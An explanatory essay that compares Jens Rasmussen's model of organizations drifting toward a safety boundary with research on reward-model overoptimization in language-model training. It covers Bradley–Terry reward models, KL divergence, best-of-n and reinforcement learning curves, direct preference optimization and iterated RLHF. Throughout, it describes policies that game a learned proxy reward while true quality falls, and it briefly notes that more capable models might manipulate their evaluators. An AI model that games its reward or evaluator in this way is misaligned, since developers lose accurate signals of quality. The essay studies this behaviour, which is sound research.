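# Reward-model overoptimization curves and the boundary of safe performance

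## Rasmussen's safety boundary and the training of AI on a learned reward

Overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers train an AI system against an imperfect measure of quality. Human judgements of quality are slow and costly to collect, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then adjust the AI system until its answers score well with that model. The answers improve at first, but with enough optimization they get worse while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, 2022) plots curves of quality against the amount of optimization.

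In safety science, Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how a system can move toward an accident while improving on the measures its members watch. Rasmussen, who had researched industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, argued that organizations under pressure to save money and effort drift toward a limit of safe operation that the people inside them cannot see. This drift resembles reward-model overoptimization, but judging how closely requires knowing both in some detail.

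### Migration toward the boundary

Rasmussen began by questioning the usual explanation of accidents, human error, which reviews often named as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. He thought this explained little, because in practice nobody follows rules to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction cannot foresee local conditions, and usually writes for one task in isolation while the worker has several to do. Civil servants can even strike by doing exactly what the rules require. An investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a formal rule before an accident by following established practice. Rasmussen argued that if that person had acted differently, some other event would very likely have triggered the accident later.

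Rasmussen proposed a model of the forces that shape behaviour, rather than a chain of errors. Every job leaves workers some freedom over how and when they do it. Rasmussen pictured all the ways of working open to them as a space of possibilities with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the boundary to economic failure cannot cover its costs. Past the boundary to unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not keep up. The third boundary, that of functionally acceptable performance, concerns safety. Past it, the work no longer does what it must, and an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible.

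Behaviour inside this space varies constantly because local conditions change from day to day and people modify how they work. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the Brownian movements of molecules in a gas. The variations have no direction of their own, but two gradients push them toward the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes activity away from economic failure and toward efficiency. Workers discover an effort gradient as they try things out, and it leads them away from excessive workload and toward the easiest method that still gets the job done. Rasmussen called the result a systematic migration toward the boundary, which can happen without anyone intending it while everyone involved does their normal work.

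Rasmussen wanted to describe organizations the way thermodynamics describes a gas, through boundary conditions and the gradients of a field, without following each molecule. His description is qualitative, though. The paper has a diagram of the space but no equations, and neither gradient has a unit. As the blog essay *Transgressing the boundaries* points out, Rasmussen wrote of a "work space", and people's behaviour is what moves in it. Readers can easily mistake the diagram for a picture of a point moving through the physical states of a plant.

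### Why the boundary is hard to see

Hazardous plants and vehicles rely on defence in depth, meaning several protections, each able to stop a fault before it becomes an accident. When somebody disables or neglects one protection, the others still hold and the system runs as before. Rasmussen's earlier paper *Critical issues in industrial risk management* contrasts this with driving through Paris in the rush hour, where a slip shows at once and the driver can correct it. Behind layered defences, faults can stay latent for a long time, and the longer they do, the more likely it is that enough of them will coincide to cause an accident.

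Meanwhile the organization keeps optimizing on what it can observe, which includes costs and output but not the remaining distance to the boundary. Some in the nuclear industry had argued in 1986 that a plant's availability, the share of time it is ready to run, could serve as an indirect index of safety, since defective equipment and poor operation reduce it. Rasmussen agreed that high availability was necessary for safety but denied that it was sufficient.

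Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes the same asymmetry as a feedback imbalance and traces it in the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific after the screw assembly that moves the tail's horizontal surface wore out and failed. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994, and in 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The time and money saved by each extension could be measured, but the loss of safety could not. Because the aircraft kept landing, each interval became the accepted starting point for the next, although Dekker points out that empirical success "is not proof of safety."

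One person's limit also depends on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger and vehicle ferry that flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrügge on 6 March 1987. The accident killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). In Rasmussen's causal tree, a shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely exceeded their loads, and those in charge of passengers took too many, which together impaired the ship's stability. The company also moved the ferry to the Zeebrügge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure. Different people in different parts of the business made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down locally,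 and the combined result was that a single human act could set off the accident. The number of passengers the ship could safely take depended on what the trucks weighed and what the shipyard had installed, and no single department had all of this information.

In this model, the boundary shifts when colleagues change what they do, so an actor cannot find it by attending only to his or her own job. For this reason Rasmussen's diagram contains a second line, the perceived boundary of acceptable performance, which lies inside the real one with an error margin between them. Safety campaigns help to keep people behind the perceived line. Rasmussen treated a campaign as a counter-gradient that pushes against the other two gradients and works only while it is kept up. He also had doubts about widening the margin, because people adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and he cited studies in which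 drivers did so after anti-lock brakes were introduced. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people near it, and let them practise coping with it. He added the commercial argument that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a large margin that then erodes unpredictably.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

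The other half of the comparison begins with a language model, which produces text in response to a prompt. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible output, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Optimizing a policy means changing those probabilities so that better outputs come up more often, which requires a person or system to judge which outputs are better.

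OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the standard method. The researchers took posts from Reddit, produced several summaries of each, and paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons and trained a reward model on the labellers' choices. A reward model of this type is a language model with an extra component that turns a post and a summary into a single number, r.

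Training fits the numbers to the choices through a simple rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. The predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rule gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change none of them. Because the scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues shifted theirs so that the starting policy averages zero.

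A reward model trained in this way summarizes the choices particular people made among particular outputs. People disagree about these choices. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The model's scores for outputs unlike any in the comparisons are extrapolations.

True quality is what people want from the output. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training pushes up. Plotting a curve of true quality would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Its score, the gold reward, determines the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and is then treated as the truth when checking them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses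 a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in the same way. Its mathematical account also uses "gold reward" for human preferences themselves, which no developer observes directly. In an experiment, however, the gold reward is still a model's score and only approximates true quality.

### Two ways to optimize a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This takes n times as much computation for every answer, but it works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, and even the best of four gave a significant gain in human preference.

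Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm alters the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, each round starting from the updated policy. Optimizing a proxy is sensible, at least up to a point, and Stiennon and colleagues had good results with this method. People preferred the summaries from their trained model of 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model roughly ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

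Stiennon and colleagues did not let the algorithm maximize the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting policy:

R = r − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a summary that is much more probable under π than under π₀. This keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

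### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The logarithm in that penalty leads to the standard measure of how much a policy has changed. Average it over the outputs that the new policy produces, and the result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the starting policy:

KL = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Two outcomes are enough to show how it works. Suppose a policy answers a question either briefly or at length, and at the start does each half the time. The reward model gives long answers a higher score, and after training the policy answers at length 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is

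0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the policy had not changed, both logarithms would be zero, and so would the divergence. If it now always gave long answers, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This follows a general rule that OpenAI gives for intuition. When a policy is restricted to a subset of its outputs, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original policy would have produced an output in that subset. Restricting a policy to outputs that it used to produce once in a thousand tries gives a divergence of 6.9 nats.

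Best-of-n sampling does something close to this, since it roughly confines the policy to the top 1/n of its outputs by proxy reward. If no two outputs tie, the exact divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the distance from n alone.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
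| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Sixty times as many samples, from 1,000 to 60,000, buy only about four more nats. For larger movements developers generally turn to reinforcement learning.

The last column gives the distance d that Gao and colleagues use in their formulas, which is the square root of the KL divergence. They take the root because KL behaves like a squared distance. In the two-answer example, a shift from 50 to 55 per cent long answers gives a KL of 0.005, and a shift from 50 to 60 per cent gives 0.020, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL and doubles d.

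KL divergence does not show which way a policy has moved. A policy that moved to 90 per cent brief answers would also be 0.368 nats from its start, although the reward model would score it lower than before. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add to the KL divergence without raising either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence therefore measures optimization pressure only when the method used to change the policy is aimed at raising the proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues define the problem this way, as maximizing the expected proxy reward within a fixed limit on KL divergence. Pressure increases with a higher limit, a weaker penalty, a longer training run or a larger n.

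### Goodhart's law and the common question

Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people adopt it as their target. Goodhart's own version was that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the more familiar version to Strathern in 1997, the year of Rasmussen's paper. A reward model is a measure that developers deliberately use as a target, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the gold reward rises at first and later falls, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

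Researchers have already used Rasmussen's ideas in computing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies migration to the running of AI systems and concludes that someone must be assigned to watch for it once a system is in use. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) quantifies the observable part of his model for software that changes over time. Neither is about reward curves, and nobody seems to have published the claim that such a curve measures migration.

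It would be useful if overoptimization curves could show where Rasmussen's boundary of acceptable performance lies. He didn't place the boundary on a measured scale, and people in the organizations he described tend to learn where it was from an accident report. An overoptimization curve has an axis measured in nats and a peak that an experimenter can locate. The comparison depends on whether a policy that moves away from its starting point under pressure to raise a proxy reward is migrating in Rasmussen's sense, and whether anything on the curve marks the boundary.

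## What the overoptimization experiments measured

### A curve judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments to test how hard they could optimize against a reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They used an earlier version of their summarization reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three quarters of the final dataset. They then trained a range of policies against this model by reinforcement learning, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy. Another policy ended up about 250 nats away.

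Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries written by the Reddit posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The policy at 250 nats produced strange summaries. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a colleague watching Netflix follow almost the same pattern, with the same misspelt verb, a row of question marks and a closing plea. Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries, though long and poor, still conveyed the rough gist of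 the posts.

They also measured best-of-n, up to n = 2,048, against three reward models and ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. Human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. How far one can optimize before quality falls therefore depends on the proxy.

A finer curve would have required much more human labelling, and collecting the training comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. Researchers estimate each point on a human-judged curve by counting how often people prefer the policy's summaries. If people prefer them half the time, 100 comparisons give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500. A curve with twenty points of that precision needs 50,000 comparisons, more than were used to train the reward model under test. Measuring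 how the curve changes with the size of the reward model would take 50,000 comparisons for each size.

### A larger model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a gold reward. It came from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow written instructions. Scoring another answer takes little computation, so they could measure as many points as they liked.

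The starting policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations of responses to a broad range of instructions. For each comparison, a policy generated two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

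Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, except in an experiment on the penalty. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. For best-of-n, they drew one large pool of answers per prompt and used it to calculate the expected score of the best of n answers for any smaller n. This gives much less noisy results than drawing a fresh sample for each n.

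This design leaves out the disagreement among real labellers, since the answer with the higher gold-model score is always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities set by the gold model's confidence, but found the results noisier. The design has since become a common test bed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual justification that a small proxy imitating a large gold model simulates a developer's reward model imitating people. The analogy is imperfect because two reward models may share mistakes that people would not make.

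### Two formulas for the gold reward

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues tried various formulas and settled on one for each method, in terms of the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

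R is the gold reward, which is zero at the start by definition. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve and take different values for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength, also written β.

Dividing both sides by d makes the coefficients easier to interpret, because R/d is the average gold reward gained per unit of distance. For best-of-n, this average starts at α and falls by β with each unit of distance. A large α means that gold reward rises quickly at first, and a large β means that the average soon drops. For reinforcement learning, the average falls by 0.69β each time the distance doubles, so it declines much more slowly at large distances. In this case α is the gold reward at a distance of 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

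The example in the table uses α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.2 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning. These are round numbers chosen to show the shapes of the curves, not measured values.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 25 | out of reach | 1.78 |
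| 8 | 64 | out of reach | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | out of reach | 0.07 |

The turning point is the amount of optimization pressure at which the gold reward is highest. In this example, it lies between distances 2 and 3 for best-of-n and between 4 and 5 for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so it falls as steeply as it rose, while the reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually than it rose. Best-of-n can't go much beyond a distance of 3 in practice, because a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

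Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or a KL divergence of about 6 nats. To test it on data that had not influenced that choice, they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula, fitted only to the earlier data, predicted the new gold rewards well. This is the best evidence in the paper that the curves are regular enough to extrapolate, although the distance used in the formula, the square root of the KL divergence, grew by only 30 per cent. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. That test is weaker because they had already seen the whole runs when they chose the formula.

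### Why the two methods need separate curves

The gold reward rises and then falls at much larger KL divergences in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the initial policy, a best-of-n policy may therefore be well past the peak in gold reward while a reinforcement learning policy is still improving. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but should not be used to compare methods.

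Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward than on a plot of gold reward against distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human labellers, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally when the policies had the same average proxy reward, although the reinforcement learning policy was farther from its start.

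### What changes the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the amount of data used to train it, the size of the policy and the strength of the KL penalty.

The experiments on reward model size all used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and reward models trained on 90,000 comparisons. Both coefficients of the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every reward model, while β decreased as the models grew. The fitted curves therefore all have the same height at a distance of 1 and diverge beyond it. A larger reward model added little to the early gains, but the policy improved for longer and lost less afterwards. Because the trends are smooth, a developer can fit them on small reward models and predict the peak gold reward for a larger one.

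More data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not change as regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, the negative logarithm of one half. Averaged over the different sizes, models that had seen 2,000 comparisons once had a loss of 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better gold rewards. Larger reward models did not need much less data than small ones to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

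Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the training data improved a reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the parameters improved it by about 1.8 per cent. Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss, though they described their evidence as weak. If they are right, a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons could indicate how much optimization it can withstand.

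The researchers optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, expecting the larger policy to exploit the reward model's faults sooner. To their surprise, the gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Results were similar with a second reward model 250 times the size of the first.

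Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later writers have reached the opposite view. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider set of failures in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, and argues that these get worse as models become more capable. The two positions are compatible if capability matters mainly once a policy can manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

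The KL penalty, though popular, did not improve the gold reward a policy achieved at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, with the same gold reward as an unpenalized policy at that distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalized policy did have a higher proxy reward at any given distance, but this only widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The researchers cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training algorithm's settings.

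Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change from one update to the next and so slows its movement away from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Where the formulas fit badly

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small distances. As d approaches zero, −ln d grows without limit, so the formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the gold reward can rise. Suppose that the gold rewards of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, the gain from a policy at KL divergence K is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

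gain ≤ σ √(2K) = 1.41 σ d

With σ = 1, no method can gain more than 1.41 units of gold reward per unit of distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula exceeds this limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. It therefore shouldn't be used to describe the very start of training, though most of the behavior of interest occurs at much larger divergences.

Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) to make the initial slope finite, but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), with a third coefficient γ. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law behave much like the logarithm, so they kept the simpler logarithmic formula.

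The proxy reward, which is the score a developer sees in ordinary training, was harder to predict than the gold reward, and they reported no satisfactory formula for it. For both methods, it seemed eventually to grow roughly in proportion to d. But a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly because the real curve bends slightly downward, and fits to the early part of the data underestimated the proxy reward later on.

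Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be quite different. In one example, Gao and colleagues gave the 1.2-billion-parameter policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among its answers.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Answer chosen, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
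| 1 | Mussels, with remarks on clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as n grows, because the proxy picks its highest-scoring answer from an ever larger pool. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again, ending at its highest value. From this question alone, one would conclude that more optimization was still worthwhile at n = 30,000. But a turning point describes a policy's average reward over a set of prompts, and the answers to some prompts may already be getting worse while that average is still rising. The gold model also scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge".

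### Optimization without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy on human comparisons directly, without first building a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal policy for a given reward multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. DPO uses this relation in reverse, inferring rewards from how the probabilities have changed. If one output's probability has grown by a larger factor than another's for the same prompt, the policy behaves as if the first output had a higher reward. This implicit reward is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, times the penalty strength.

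DPO puts the implicit reward into the loss that would normally train a reward model. For each comparison, training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same implicit rewards with different losses. IPO penalizes any deviation from a fixed gap between the two rewards, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

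Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so they might avoid overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using the Reddit summarization task with 92,000 comparisons. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using all three methods and seven penalty strengths, for 63 combinations in all. Instead of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge whether a policy's summary was better than the one in the dataset. They evaluated each policy on 256 posts and randomized the order of the summaries to avoid bias.

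With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and KL divergence grew. It also fell within single training runs. With weak penalties, most policies performed best after 25 per cent of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept increasing. This decline began before the policy had seen any example twice, so it differs from the familiar overfitting that occurs when a model sees the same examples many times. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the training comparisons, which don't constrain the probability of answers outside them.

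Larger policies overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved much farther than the others at the same penalty strength and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy hardly mattered, but that larger reward models overoptimized less. Their findings are compatible with these results because in direct methods the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

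The usual training statistics gave little indication of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward picked the preferred answer. For IPO they found a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both.

They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues to the win rates, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the formula, which includes a logarithm. These fits suggest that d is a sensible horizontal axis, but they do not favour the logarithmic shape over the quadratic one. The two are hard to tell apart with only 256 posts, because a win rate near 50 per cent then has a standard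 error of about 3 percentage points. They differ most far beyond the turning point, so the choice between them matters a good deal when predicting how far performance could fall.

### Later experiments with other models

Almost all the results in the original study came from one model family and one set of prompts, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT. Rafailov and colleagues repeated their own finding with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 extended the work in other directions.

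*RePO* (2025) introduces a direct method that doesn't use the starting policy during training, so it has no KL divergence to plot. The paper instead measures distance by the average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, again with GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning still fits accurately. The hump therefore doesn't depend on measuring distance by KL divergence. However, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular measure of distance, because a formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit a single hump on more than one scale.

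Aouad and colleagues updated the gold-model design, using a gold model at least 17 times the size of any of their proxies, which had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, on 128 prompts held out from the proxies' training. They also simulated idealized reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled answers according to their proxy reward. With both methods, the highest gold reward a policy could reach kept rising, but more and more slowly, as they trained the proxy on more comparisons.

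They tested the original design's simplifying assumption that labels are perfectly consistent. Drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gap in gold reward, changed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels. The relation between data and peak gold reward kept its shape, with a slightly looser fit, so it does not seem to depend on perfectly consistent labels. However, their analysis covers the height of the peak, not the shape of the decline after it. They list human preferences and actual policy training among the things still to be tested.

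Both studies by OpenAI researchers optimized against a reward model that stayed fixed. Developers often work in rounds instead, collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, training a new reward model and optimizing again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply for this. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the coefficients are the same in each round, then

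R = k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

Working in k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward. Each extra round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd and the fourth 0.29βd. This calculation assumes that the total distance is the sum of the rounds' distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. The researchers repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains in gold reward shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

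Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Some of that advantage may come from having more data. Each round covered only 1,000 instructions, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable, but it discarded the progress of earlier rounds and limited how far the policy could be optimized. When Wolf and colleagues instead carried over all or part of the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

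## Whether movement along the curve is migration

An overoptimization curve shows migration in Rasmussen's sense only if something moves through a space of options, driven by a steady gradient. The signal that steers the movement must give no warning of the limit, and the movement must cross that limit in normal operation, without a fault or bad intention. Reinforcement learning meets these conditions fairly well, but best-of-n sampling doesn't, because nothing moves through the space of options.

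### Selection rules and training paths

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy, however many outputs the developer draws. Gao and colleagues calculated the rewards for every n from the same pool of answers, so the points on their best-of-n curve have no order in time. Each point shows the result of applying a different selection rule to the same model, much as a dose-response chart shows separate groups of patients on different doses.

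A company could still migrate along such a curve. Suppose it gives users the best of 4 answers, sees higher scores with 16, and moves to 64 a few months later. Its practice would then drift in small steps, as the greasing interval did before the Alaska Airlines crash. But Rasmussen's cost gradient would push the company toward generating fewer candidates, because each additional one makes the final answer more expensive.

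In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, so the run traces a path. Without a penalty, the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The points in Rasmussen's work space are ways of working. A policy is comparable because it describes behaviour by giving the probability of each output. In *Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen describe an operating point that gradients keep moving, and call it stable when its movements are small. In this sense, a policy is not stable while it trains without a penalty, though a strong penalty eventually makes it settle.

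Some reinforcement learning curves join the end points of separate runs. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, plotted policies trained with different penalties. This may not matter much, because Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on the distance reached, whatever the penalty. Rasmussen wanted to describe the field in which behaviour moves rather than individual paths, and a curve that is the same across runs looks like a property of the field. However, best-of-n gives a different gold reward at the same distance, so the curve also depends on the optimization method.

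A single measurement of the distance to a limit is not enough to establish migration. In one example, *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* tracks how often software repeats failed requests, with a limit of 50 per cent on the share of attempts that are repeats. Two test runs were equally far from the limit, at 16.67 per cent, but the share had just fallen to that level in one and risen to it in the other. When the paper lowers the limit to 20 per cent for the run with the rising share, the calculated distance drops from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software is behaving exactly as before.

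Anyone measuring migration needs a history of the policy's movement and has to separate that movement from shifts in the limit, which here is the curve's turning point. A recorded training run supplies the history. The turning point stays fixed as long as the proxy, the gold model and the training method stay the same, but it can shift when a developer trains a new reward model, even if the policy has not moved.

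### The gradient

In reinforcement learning the gradient is literal, because the algorithm estimates which small changes to the policy's parameters would raise the proxy reward and then makes them. Rasmussen's workers do something similar when they try out variations and keep the ones that save effort. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* does not measure organizational pressures, but an experimenter who trains a policy knows the pressure exactly, having chosen the reward function that creates it.

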